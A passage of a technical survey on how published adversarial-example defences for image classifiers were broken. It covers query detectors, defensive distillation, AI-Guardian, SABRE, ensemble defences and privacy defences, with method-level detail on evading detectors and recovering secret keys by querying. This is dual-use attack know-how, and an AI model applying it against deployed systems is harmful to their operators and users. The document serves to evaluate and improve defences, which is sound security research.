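A query attack sends many similar pictures, which ordinary users rarely do. Stateful defences store a compact description of each query, compare each new query with the stored ones, and reject it or ban the account if the match is too close. Blacklight, one of the best known, keeps a single record for all users, so opening new accounts doesn't help the attacker. Its designers reported that no attack succeeded against it, including attacks that rotated or shifted each picture to disguise the similarity. They estimated that an attacker who waited for the record to reset each day would need about three years to finish an attack.

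Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, tested Blacklight and three similar defences. They first repeated the standard attacks and confirmed that none succeeded against Blacklight. They then adapted six attacks to the defences. In the adapted attacks, the attacker uses rejections to learn which queries the detector flags as too similar, and can then keep queries far enough apart while still making progress.

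On every dataset Feng and colleagues tried, at least one adapted attack succeeded 99% to 100% of the time against each defence. Against Blacklight, the success rate of NES rose from 0% to 99% on CIFAR-10 and to 100% on ImageNet. The attacker remained strictly black-box and didn't need to know which defence was running, or whether there was one. The attacks still succeeded at high rates when Feng and colleagues adjusted Blacklight's settings to catch queries that were less alike. The stricter settings forced the attacker to send more queries, but at the prices of commercial services this added only $1 to $18.

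Noise made the measured attacks less successful within a fixed number of queries, especially when combined with adversarial training. The query detectors, by contrast, appeared perfect until the attacker adapted, and then failed almost completely.

An attacker with their own model can bypass a query detector. A white-box attacker can run the whole search on a private copy of the target and send the target only the finished image. A transfer attacker can do the same with a substitute model that needs no queries to train. The detector then receives a single query with nothing similar before it, and the classifier is as easy to fool as it was without the defence.

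## Case reports: single defences from claim to break

Blacklight appeared perfect until other researchers adapted their attacks to it. Three image defences, defensive distillation, AI-Guardian and SABRE, failed in the same way, and researchers published enough detail about each to trace the false result to a particular design choice or line of code.

### Defensive distillation

Distillation began as a way to shrink networks: a developer trains a large network, then trains a small one to reproduce its outputs. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, turned it into a defence by giving both networks the same design. Their method changes the softmax, the last step of a classifier, which converts the network's raw scores *z* (called logits) into probabilities:

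$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_{l} e^{z_l(x)/T}}$$

*T* is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. The developer then follows four steps:

1. Train a first network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Label every training picture with that network's probabilities. A badly written 7 might get 60% for "7" and 40% for "1".
3. Train a second network on these labels at the same temperature.
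4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network into use.

Papernot and colleagues expected the softer labels to stop the network from becoming overconfident, so its output would change less when someone altered the picture slightly. They also calculated that a higher temperature shrinks the gradient if the logits stay the same.

Distillation cut the success rate of JSMA, an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount, from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. An attack counted as a success if it produced a chosen wrong label by altering at most 112 input values. Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 percentage points, and some gradients shrank by a factor of 10³⁰. The protection also grew with the distillation temperature. On MNIST, JSMA succeeded 91% of the time at a temperature of 1, about 25% at 5 and 1.34% at 20.

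*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) added a test with the fast gradient sign method and found that the defence cut the attack's success rate from 88% to under 1.5%. Both this test and the original paper's used existing attacks that had not been adapted to the defence. The original paper conceded that other attacks might work, but said of an attacker who knew about the defence that "it is not clear how he could exploit this to adapt its attack".

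Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found a way to break defensive distillation. During training, the softmax divides the logits by a temperature of 100, so the network learns to make them about 100 times larger. When the developer sets the temperature back to 1, the division stops but the logits remain large. Carlini and Wagner measured their average size at 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

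Suppose an ordinary network chooses between two labels and scores the correct one 5 higher than the wrong one. The wrong label then has a probability of about 0.7%, and a small change to the picture shifts it noticeably. In the distilled network the gap is 500, and the wrong label's probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds both this probability and the gradient to zero, so the last step of the network causes a vanishing gradient.

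The main remedy was to divide the logits by *T* again while computing the attack:

$$\hat{F}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\left(Z(x)/T\right)$$

where *Z*(*x*) is the full list of logits. Dividing every logit by the same number doesn't change which one is largest, so any picture that fools the rescaled network also fools the one in use. With this change and a simpler rule for choosing pixels, JSMA produced the chosen wrong label for 96.4% of MNIST digits, altering 36 pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network. Carlini and Wagner concede that this comparison is not entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks.

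Carlini and Wagner's longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), introduced three new attacks, one for each common way of measuring the size of a change. All three succeeded on every picture, with or without distillation. Distillation made the attacker change the pictures a little more. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between the original and altered pictures rose from 0.33 to 0.60, but 0.60 is about a third of the distance produced by changing every colour value by 8 levels.

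They also repeated the temperature experiment. With JSMA, they saw the same steep fall in attack success as the designers had. With their own attack, temperature had almost no relation to the size of the change needed to fool the model (a correlation of −0.05). The designers had varied the strength of their defence, as a careful tester should, and found that attacks became harder, but they had measured how well the defence hid the gradient rather than how robust it made the model.

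Dividing the logits by *T* did not make the fast gradient sign method work, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, accepted that attackers could evade the original defence and that it masked gradients. Their revised version keeps the temperature at 1 and adds an "outlier" class for inputs the first network is uncertain about. This time they tested against one of Carlini and Wagner's attacks and used transfer attacks to look for gradient masking. White-box and transfer attacks had similar success rates, which suggests less masking than before. They reported that Carlini and Wagner's attack still succeeded with some settings, and called their evaluation preliminary because it covered only MNIST.

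### AI-Guardian

AI-Guardian, which a leading security conference accepted in 2023, relies on secrets instead of a change in training temperature. Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, describes three of them: a mask *M* that marks certain pixels, a pattern *Z* to paste over those pixels, and a permutation *P* that reshuffles the labels. Pasting the pattern onto a picture *x* gives

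$$t(x) = M \cdot x + (1 - M) \cdot Z$$

where *M* is 0 at the covered pixels and 1 elsewhere. The developer trains a classifier *f* to label ordinary pictures correctly, but to give the reshuffled label when the pattern is present. The defended system pastes in the pattern, runs the classifier and undoes the reshuffling:

$$g(x) = P^{-1}\left(f(t(x))\right)$$

If the reshuffling turns 3 into 7, for example, the classifier labels a plain 3 as "3" and a 3 with the pattern as "7". The system then translates the "7" back to "3". An attacker may find a change that makes *f* label the plain picture "8", but that change may have no effect once the pattern is added.

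The designers claimed 98% robustness. They assumed that the attacker has the weights of *f* and can query the defended system for its scores, but doesn't know the secrets. In their view, an attacker would have to hack the server to get them. This breaks the rule in the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues that querying the system must not reveal a secret. Carlini recovered all three secrets without hacking anything:

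1. Mask: changing a covered pixel has no effect, because the pattern replaces it. Carlini queried the system with a black picture and then with one picture for each pixel, in which only that pixel was lit. If the scores stayed the same, the pixel was covered. For an MNIST digit this takes 785 queries.
2. Permutation: the classifier has learned to switch from each label to its reshuffled partner after a modest change to the picture. Carlini therefore looked for the wrong label that was easiest to reach from each correct one, using only the public classifier.
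3. Pattern: Carlini started with a guess and adjusted it by gradient descent until a private copy of the system gave the same scores as the real one. This could reuse the answers to the earlier queries.

Each step worked perfectly on 100 models that Carlini trained with different secrets. An attacker who has the secrets can run an ordinary gradient attack on the whole system. On the designers' own MNIST models, with changes of up to a quarter of the range from black to white, this attack reduced accuracy to 0% and gave 92% of pictures the wrong label Carlini had chosen.

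Carlini picked AI-Guardian partly because its published evaluation made it look "obviously insecure". The designers reported that attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time even when each pixel could change by twice the full range from black to white. With that budget an attacker can replace any picture with any other, so the true success rate must be 100%. They also reported a success rate below 15% when the attacker could replace the central 90% of the picture. In one plot, an attack succeeded 20% of the time with a budget of 0.75 but less than 10% with a budget of 1.0, although the larger budget allows every change the smaller one does. These results mean the attacks were failing for reasons unrelated to robustness. The designers had also never tried to extract the defence's secrets by querying the system.

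GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, wrote the attack code from Carlini's instructions. It often got routine code right the first time, and made its errors in the more complicated parts. Carlini supplied the ideas, including several that failed, such as trying to recover the pattern before the permutation. He fixed some simple bugs by hand and was certain he would have written the code faster without GPT-4. Researchers have since tested whether AI agents can break defences without human help.

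AI-Guardian's designers released their source code, discussed the defence with Carlini and acknowledged that the attack works.

### SABRE

The same conference accepted SABRE a year later. It filters each picture and passes the result to an adversarially trained classifier. According to Carlini, its designers reported that the defence reduced the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%, with changes of up to 8/255.

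The designers described their filter as fully differentiable, so projected gradient descent could have followed its true gradient. But one line of their evaluation code wrapped the filter in BPDA, which is meant for components without a useful gradient, and this replaced a good gradient with a much worse one. When Carlini removed the wrapper, accuracy on MNIST fell below 5%, and increasing the attack from seven steps to 100 reduced it to 0%. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% within the original budget.

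The published results were already suspicious, because accuracy was higher under 100 steps of projected gradient descent than under one step of the fast gradient sign method. A properly run iterative attack should do at least as well as a single-step attack, since the attacker can always keep the single-step image if further steps don't improve on it. If the extra steps make the attack worse, its gradient is probably wrong.

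The designers replied that standard implementations of the attack keep altering a picture after the model misclassifies it, so later steps can undo an earlier success. This could explain some of the difference, but it would also mean that the reported accuracy included pictures on which the attack had already succeeded.

Two other figures were impossible under a competent attack. A classifier of spoken commands scored 83.57% without an attack and 95.68% under a 20-step attack, but a competent attack cannot raise accuracy, because the attacker can always leave the recording unchanged. SABRE also kept about 93% accuracy when each input value could change by half its range, which is enough to turn every picture the same grey and leave a classifier guessing. The designers replied that theory does not guarantee an attack will find such changes, but turning a picture grey requires no search. Carlini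 found that GPT-4 could spot both problems when given the 2019 checklist and a screenshot of the paper.

The designers accepted that the first attack worked, then revised the defence three times. Carlini broke each revision with a very small change to the attack.

| Version | What spoiled the gradient | Change to the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | An unnecessary BPDA wrapper | Removed the wrapper | 0% accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10 |
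| First revision | A rounding function whose gradient pointed the wrong way almost everywhere | Put BPDA around the rounding | 100% attack success on CIFAR-10, 21% on MNIST |
| Second revision, May 2024 | Rounding to eight levels, with a gradient of zero | Ignored the rounding while building the attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from an apparent 90% to 0% |
| Third revision, June 2024 | Unknown, but the standard attack raised accuracy to 100% | Reversed the direction of every step | 4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, below the 10% expected from guessing |

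By Carlini's account, the designers first said that rounding had always been part of SABRE but was too minor to describe. They later removed the rounding and said that the version without it matched their original experiments, which contradicts their first statement. They were also unwilling to check the adversarial examples Carlini sent them for the last version.

The SABRE paper claimed robustness against adaptive attacks. In their written reply, SABRE's designers explained that they meant choosing the best of several existing attacks for each input, and that they considered designing an attack against SABRE itself to be outside the scope of their paper. This misunderstanding of the term "adaptive attack" may explain much of the affair.

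### Ensemble everything everywhere

A more recent case shows that attackers make coding errors too. In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that makes several noisy copies of a picture at different resolutions, then lets many layers of the network vote on the label. A voting rule called CrossMax limits each layer's contribution.

The designers claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training, and one test gave the claim some support. When they altered a blank image to make the model classify it as a cat, with no limit on the size of the changes, cat-like features appeared. This often happens with robust models and suggests that the gradient is useful.

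Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its designers' public code and found that both the random noise and CrossMax masked the gradient. They built adversarial pictures on a copy that averaged the layers' votes instead of using CrossMax, then tested them on the real defence. The table shows the defence's accuracy on 100 test pictures as they strengthened the attack. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection with 100 classes.

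| Attack, up to 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, built on the copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaging over the random choices | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Also using more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

These are corrected figures. In their first version, Zhang and colleagues reported robustness near zero. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found that their attack had exceeded its own limit on changes to the picture. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured the allowed change from the previous round's output instead of the original picture, so a limit of 8/255 could grow to 160/255. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged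 the error and now recommend saving the finished pictures and checking them with a separate program.

Fort measured more than 20% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 with a stronger version of the defence and called the result preliminary. That is better than the 13.8% in the table but less than half of the original 48%. Fort also questioned whether every successful attack should count as a failure. When a lecture audience was shown two of the altered pictures and a short list of possible labels, they mostly agreed with the model's "wrong" answers, such as that a house was a road. If changes of up to 8/255 can alter what people see, that limit is too large for some pictures, but two examples can't show how many. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their own alterations were recognisable and others were not.

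### Dummy classes

An attack with a good gradient can also fail if it optimises the wrong objective. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) proposes giving each real class a "dummy" partner, so a ten-class model has twenty possible outputs. Training steers altered pictures of cats towards "dummy cat", which the system reports as "cat".

AutoAttack tries to make some other class score higher than "cat", and the easiest one to raise is "dummy cat". The final answer is then still correct. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, instead lowered the scores of both classes together. For a correct class *y* among *K* real classes, their attack succeeds when

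$$\max(z_y, z_{y+K}) < \max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+K\}} z_i$$

On CIFAR-10, the defence's robust accuracy fell from 58.61% under AutoAttack to 29.52%. Two variants fell from 57.18% to 31.32% and from 50.18% to 39.83%. All three kept some robustness, probably because they also use adversarial training. But ordinary adversarial training kept 47% at the same budget in Athalye and colleagues' tests, so the dummy classes may have made the model easier to attack. The comparison is rough because the networks differ.

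### From single cases to a failure rate

A case report can refute a claim of near-perfect protection, provided that the altered images stay within the perturbation budget. A good one can also identify what caused the false result. Carlini changed only one line of SABRE's evaluation code, so that line must have been the cause.

Single cases like these cannot show how often new defences fail, however many there are. Carlini chose AI-Guardian because it looked weak, and researchers who fail to break a defence probably publish less often. Studies of many defences give a better idea of the failure rate, although the researchers in the studies below also chose their targets. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) lists three such studies, covering ten, nine and thirteen defences, in which attackers got past 30 of the 32.

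## Re-examinations of classifier defences

Five studies published between 2017 and 2020 attacked 37 defences in total and got past 35. The two that held were both forms of adversarial training. Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detectors in the first study. He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether combining weak defences produces a strong one in *Adversarial Example Defenses*. Athalye and colleagues attacked nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Athalye and Carlini (2018) attacked two from a computer-vision conference in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen more in 2020.

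| Defences tested | Earlier evaluation | Result of the new attacks | Compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten detectors, 2017 | Almost no adaptive attacks | All ten evaded | Five required no larger change to the picture; the others up to 95% more |
| Three combined defences, 2017 | Attacks that ignored the defence | All three evaded | Changes 1.6 to 3.4 times as large |
| Nine from ICLR, 2018 | White-box claims, about a third tested with adaptive attacks | Six broken completely, one partly; two held | The six kept 0% to 9% accuracy |
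| Two from CVPR, 2018 | Called white-box, but one faced only attacks that ignored it | 0% accuracy for both | No better |
| Thirteen, 2020 | Nearly all included adaptive attacks | All thirteen circumvented | Most no better than the model without the defence |

### Ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner measured how much, on average, an attacker had to change a picture before the classifier gave it a chosen wrong label and the detector let it through. They aimed for attacks strong enough that a defender willing to reject half of all unaltered pictures would still catch no more than half of the altered ones.

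Several detectors did badly even against attacks that were not adapted to them. One, which used the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of the images made with simple methods such as the fast gradient sign method. Carlini and Wagner then tested it against a stronger attack that was not designed to evade it. The best version of the detector they could train caught 81% of the images made with this attack, but also flagged 28% of ordinary images.

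To evade a detector deliberately, the attacker needs a single objective that covers both networks. Let *Z*(*x*) be the classifier's scores for its *N* labels, and let *D*(*x*) be a detector score that is above zero when the detector flags the picture. Carlini and Wagner combined them into a classifier with one extra label, "adversarial":

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z(x)_i & \text{if } i \le N \\ (D(x)+1)\,\max_j Z(x)_j & \text{if } i = N+1 \end{cases}$$

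If the highest ordinary score is 10, the extra label scores 15 and wins when *D*(*x*) is 0.5, but scores 5 and loses when *D*(*x*) is −0.5. Any picture that *G* gives a wrong ordinary label has therefore fooled the classifier and passed the detector, so the attacker can run a standard attack on *G*. One of the detectors had caught 98% of altered MNIST digits when the attacker ignored it. The attack on *G* evaded it every time, and the average distance between the original and altered digits rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

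Another detector relied on a quirk of MNIST. It used principal component analysis, which rewrites each picture as a sum of standard patterns. The patterns that matter least in ordinary digits had unusual weights in adversarial ones. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the borders of the pictures. The top two rows of an MNIST picture are black 99.9% of the time, and existing attacks often changed them. An attacker could avoid this by leaving the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the difference between ordinary and adversarial pictures disappeared.

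The most effective detector randomly switched off neurons and flagged a picture if the classifier's answers varied. On MNIST it raised the average distance from 2.05 to 3.68. A method that compared each picture with typical examples of its label did about as well on MNIST. It was useless on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the adversarial pictures looked more typical than the originals.

### Combining weak defences

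Even if each detector can be evaded on its own, an attacker might struggle to evade several at once. Warren He and colleagues tested this idea on two published combinations and one of their own.

Feature squeezing, one of the published combinations of defences, compares the classifier's answers for three versions of a picture: the original, one with fewer colours and one smoothed with a filter. If the answers differ too much, the system flags the picture. Its designers reported 99.74% accuracy in telling ordinary from adversarial pictures. Warren He and colleagues searched for adversarial pictures that received the same wrong label in all three versions, and found one for every original they tried. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between the original and adversarial pictures rose from 0.214 without a defence to 0.601 with feature squeezing.

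With feature squeezing, the distance between original and adversarial MNIST images rose from 1.38 to 4.76. Warren He and colleagues call this "still very small", but Carlini and Wagner had judged that people begin to notice changes to MNIST digits at a distance of about 3.8. Feature squeezing therefore gave some protection on MNIST, though far less than its designers' figure suggested.

He and colleagues built their own combination from three of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner had broken, rejecting any picture that at least one of them flagged. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between original and adversarial pictures rose from 0.11 to 0.18, still too small a change to see. The detectors shared weaknesses, which made it easier to evade all three. Pictures built to evade one of them also evaded the second 92% of the time and the third 51%.

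### Two conferences in 2018

Athalye and colleagues set out to test every defence at ICLR 2018 that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Gradient masking explained most of the failures, including those of thermometer encoding and PixelDefend.

One of the nine papers proposed transforming images before classification. Its most elaborate method, image quilting, rebuilds each image from patches of clean ones. The designers reported over 60% accuracy on ImageNet for their strongest defences and considered it "particularly crucial" that an attacker could not see the defences' random choices. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% by averaging over those choices and approximating the missing gradients.

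Another paper proposed detecting adversarial images by their distances from neighbouring examples. The method failed against an attacker who ignored it and simply made the classifier very confident in the wrong label.

Athalye and Carlini broke both CVPR defences with existing techniques. They used BPDA against Pixel Deflection, which replaces random pixels with nearby ones and then removes the resulting noise. Against the denoising network, they used the same attack as Uesato and colleagues. They reduced both defences to 0% accuracy on ImageNet with changes of up to 4/255, a smaller budget than the designers had allowed. They also forced a chosen wrong label at least 97% of the time.

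### "Oblivious" as a target

The denoiser's designers had described their tests as white-box, but added that the attacks "should be called oblivious attacks according to Carlini and Wagner's definition". The attacker had the classifier's weights but didn't know about the denoiser.

Carlini and Wagner had introduced the oblivious attacker, who is unaware of the defence, in the preprint of their study of detectors. (The published version uses the term "zero-knowledge".) They used it as a preliminary test, since a detector that failed against this attacker did not need to be tested against a stronger one. Athalye and Carlini objected to its new use as a standard for defences to meet, because it had been defined only to show that some defences failed even against a weak attacker. "Security against oblivious attacks is not useful", they wrote, since many earlier schemes already had it and any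 serious attacker would consider that a defence might be present.

The denoiser's designers disclosed what they had tested, but a reader who saw "white-box" in the paper could easily assume that the attacker had access to the whole system.

The practice continued after this exchange. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen papers, one of which devoted much of its main text to oblivious attacks. They recommended that designers keep such results as a sanity check but move them to an appendix.

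### Thirteen defences, most already tested with adaptive attacks

In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues estimated that the share of defences evaluated with adaptive attacks had risen from almost none in the 2017 study to a third in the ICLR study and nearly all in their own, although their case notes describe three of the thirteen as having no such evaluation. Most designers understood that they had to attack their own defences, but their evaluations failed because the attacks were badly designed.

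#### The Odds are Odd

The defence called The Odds are Odd, which had done well on CIFAR-10 in Mahmood and colleagues' black-box tests, adds random noise to a picture and watches the classifier's scores. Suppose the classifier predicts class *y*, and let *i* be any other class. The detector computes how much the lead of *y* over *i* shrinks when noise δ is added:

$$\bar\Delta_{y,i}(x) = \underbrace{z_y(x) - z_i(x)}_{\text{lead without noise}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\left[z_y(x+\delta) - z_i(x+\delta)\right]}_{\text{average lead with noise}}$$

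If the lead shrinks too much for any class *i*, the detector flags the picture. The following numbers are invented, and the threshold is 3.

| Picture | Lead without noise | Average lead with noise | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| From projected gradient descent | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| From an attack that seeks the smallest change | 0.1 | −5 | 5.1 |
| From projected gradient descent averaged over noise | 30 | 20 | 10 |
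| Built to match an ordinary picture's scores | 8 | 7 | 1 |

Projected gradient descent keeps raising the wrong label's score, which gives that label an abnormally large lead that noise can reduce. An attack that minimises the change to the picture stops just after the label flips, where a little noise flips it back. The designers' adaptive attack averaged projected gradient descent over the noise. This made the wrong label more stable, but the attack still maximised that label's lead, so the detector kept catching its pictures. The designers claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255.

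Tramèr and colleagues reasoned that a successful picture should be no more confident than an ordinary one and no less stable. They chose an unaltered picture *x*ₜ from another class and altered the original until the classifier gave it almost the same scores:

$$\min_{x'} \; \lVert z(x') - z(x_t) \rVert_2^2$$

This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the pictures. A more computationally demanding version of the detector, which used ten kinds of noise, caught 10%. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the new objective over the noise, the detector caught none. The designers had already used averaging, so the improvement came from changing the attack's objective. Tramèr and colleagues note that matching scores is harder on an adversarially trained classifier, and they leave open how well the detector would work with one.

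#### Mixup Inference

The flaw in the evaluation of Mixup Inference was in the way its designers averaged. The defence blends each input with other pictures *s*ₖ and averages the classifier's scores over the blends:

$$\hat z(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} z\big(0.6\,x + 0.4\,s_k\big)$$

Blending shrinks the attacker's changes, so a change of 8 levels becomes 4.8. It also moves the picture far from the point where the attacker computed the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues tested a version with 15 blends and an adversarially trained classifier.

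The designers ran projected gradient descent several times on the same picture and averaged the final results. Each run was a poor attack on the defence, and there was little reason to expect their average to be a good one. The designers' own results suggested as much, since on an adversarially trained classifier the adaptive attack did about as well as one that ignored the defence, although knowing the defence should help a great deal.

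Tramèr and colleagues ran a single attack of 50 steps. At each step they blended the current picture with a fresh set of 15 others, averaged the resulting scores, computed the gradient of the loss on that average, and moved the picture by one level.

| CIFAR-10, up to 8/255 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Classifier without Mixup Inference | 42.5% |
| With it, under an attack that ignores it | 63.4% |
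| With it, under the designers' adaptive attack | About 57% |
| With it, under Tramèr and colleagues' attack | 43.9% |

The defence's apparent gain shrank from 14.5 percentage points to 1.4, and the researchers think more steps or repetitions would lower the accuracy further. The same classifier's accuracy without the defence shows that nearly all of the robustness came from the adversarial training. A reader who saw only the 43.9% might have credited the defence with that robustness.

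#### Simpler attacks

In every one of the thirteen cases, Tramèr and colleagues' attack was simpler than the one the designers had tried. One detector accepted a picture only if its label was stable under noise but also easy to change with a gradient attack. Its designers had tried to minimise a sum of four separate terms, which is hard to do because progress on one can undo progress on another. Tramèr and colleagues first made a confidently misclassified picture *x*′ and then slid back along the line towards the original:

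$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)x$$

The search lowered α when the picture was too far from the boundary between labels and raised it when the picture was too close. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the detector flagged none of the pictures. A simple attack like this is also much easier to diagnose when it fails.

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" warns against treating its attacks as templates, because for any attack someone can build a weak defence that stops it. Some designers of the defences it re-examines had made this mistake by reusing an adaptive attack that had broken an earlier defence.

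### Why adversarial training held

Only two of the nine ICLR defences kept their claimed robustness: the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, and a variant called cascade adversarial training. The first kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was consistent with its designers' claims. The variant kept 15%, against a claimed 16%, under changes about half as large as those used on the first. Surviving a re-examination therefore shows that the designers measured their defence properly, even if it protects very little.

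The two methods used different sources of adversarial training images. Cascade training added strong adversarial examples built on a first network to the training data of a second, and used only single-step attacks on the second network itself. Mądry and colleagues recomputed many-step attacks against the network throughout its training, and their model kept over 70% accuracy under the smaller perturbation budget.

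Recomputing adversarial pictures matters because each change to the weights gives the network new weaknesses, while stored pictures show only where an earlier network was weak. For one of the ten detectors, the designers made adversarial digits on a finished network, then trained a new network to put such digits in a separate class. The new network recognised 98.5% of new adversarial digits made on the old one. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the new network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average distance rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. If the designers had kept attacking the new network as it learned, they would have found these pictures and could have trained on them.

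The attack used in training must also be strong. Two other defences had the same flaw as thermometer encoding, a component that weakened the attack used to generate their training images. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for image changes of up to about 8/255.

| Component added to adversarial training | Designers' figure | Under the new attack | Adversarial training alone |
|---|---|---|---|
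| Thermometer encoding | 80% | 30% | 47% |
| k-winners-take-all | 50.0% | 0.16% | Over 40% |
| ME-Net (deletes random pixels, then reconstructs the picture) | About 50% | 32% | Over 40% |

K-winners-take-all is designed to ruin the gradient by making the network's output jump after tiny changes to the image. Training the network against attacks that rely on this gradient was almost useless. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging gradients over 20,000 random points around the image at each step of their attack.

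Tramèr and colleagues had expected another of the thirteen defences to resist their attacks. This defence adversarially trains one detector for each class and labels a picture with the class whose detector gives the highest score. Its designers attacked it by raising the highest score among the wrong classes, but this fails if the correct class's score rises just as much. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn, trying to raise its score above all the others. Robust accuracy fell from 55% to 37%, and a longer attack with more restarts lowered it by only about another point. The defence still provided considerable robustness, though less than ordinary adversarial training.

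Even with adversarial training, which reaches 47% accuracy under attack, an attacker can fool the classifier on more than half of all pictures. Athalye and colleagues also cite evidence that training against attacks that cap the change to each colour value gives only limited protection against attacks that limit changes in some other way.

### Were the targets easy?

In most of these studies, researchers had little room to pick defences that looked weak. If they had done so, 35 failures out of 37 would be poor evidence about defences in general. Carlini and Wagner took the first seven papers that proposed detectors. The 2018 studies covered the defences claiming white-box robustness at two conferences, leaving out two with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security.

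Tramèr and colleagues chose defences more freely. They required each one to have passed peer review at one of three leading conferences and to illustrate a distinct idea. When two seemed likely to fail for the same reason, they took only one. Their choices ranged from easy targets, such as k-winners-take-all, which was designed to disrupt the gradient, to hard ones, such as the class detectors. They say they reported every defence they had initially selected, whatever the result. But looking for distinct ideas favours unusual defences over careful variations on adversarial training, so their sample should have a higher failure rate than the field as a whole.

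All 32 new designs fell short, not counting He and colleagues' combinations and the two forms of adversarial training. If these designs were independent draws from a large population of them, a true survival rate of 9% would still produce 32 failures in a row about one time in twenty. At that survival rate, if a defence's designers say it cuts an attack's success from 99% to 5%, the formula in the second section would put the attack's expected success rate at about 91%. The real uncertainty is greater because many of the designs shared ideas, and some failed only partly.

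Nicholas Carlini is an author of all five studies, so they are not fully independent of one another. However, the attackers published their code, and the designers of twelve of the thirteen defences confirmed that the attacks worked. Aleksander Mądry, who helped develop adversarial training, is also an author of the 2020 study, but adversarial training was not among the thirteen defences. He was not an author of the 2018 study that reported that it withstood attack.

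If a 2019 estimate of one re-evaluation paper for every ten papers proposing defences is right, most defences are never re-evaluated. But a single paper can re-evaluate thirteen defences, so the share that has been checked may be higher than the estimate implies.

### Defences against stealing training data

Designers of privacy defences have repeated some of the same mistakes. In a model inversion attack, an attacker uses a face-recognition model's weights to reconstruct recognisable faces from its training data. The attacker searches the faces a generative network can produce for ones the model strongly associates with a particular person.

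Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, tested nine defences against model inversion. Earlier researchers had usually run a standard attack with its published settings, even when a defence changed the gradients that the attack used. Smith and colleagues replaced the attack's loss and made its initial steps ten times as large. They measured how often a separate classifier recognised the intended person in the reconstructed face. The table gives this rate for the standard attack and the highest rate among three attacks, including the standard one, on two face datasets.

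| Model | FaceScrub, standard | FaceScrub, highest | CelebA, standard | CelebA, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | 96.9% | 45.9% | 69.5% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% | 34.0% | 35.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% | 9.2% | 30.2% |
| AT-AT | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 5.5% |

The undefended model's results show why it must be tested against the same attacks as the defence. On FaceScrub, NegLS seemed to reduce leakage by 72 percentage points, but under the stronger attacks the reduction was 28 points. Comparing NegLS's new figure of 69.2% with the undefended model's old figure of 82.3% would have understated the reduction as 13 points.

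On CelebA, the advantage of NegLS grew from 12 points to 34 because the new attacks helped far more against the undefended model than against NegLS. This may mean that NegLS works better on CelebA, but Smith and colleagues applied the same simple changes to every model, and an attack designed for NegLS might do better. The results for AT-AT barely changed on either dataset, but it is an experimental tool that deliberately sacrifices robustness to adversarial examples, and Smith and colleagues don't consider it a practical defence.

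The choice of separate classifier also affects the result. For one adversarially trained model, the usual classifier recognised 43.0% of the reconstructed FaceScrub faces, while an adversarially trained classifier recognised 90.1% of them. Smith and colleagues think this is because robust models rely on visible facial features, which also make a reconstruction recognisable. The training method that best withstood attacks on classifiers may therefore expose more of a model's training data.

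### Image cloaking

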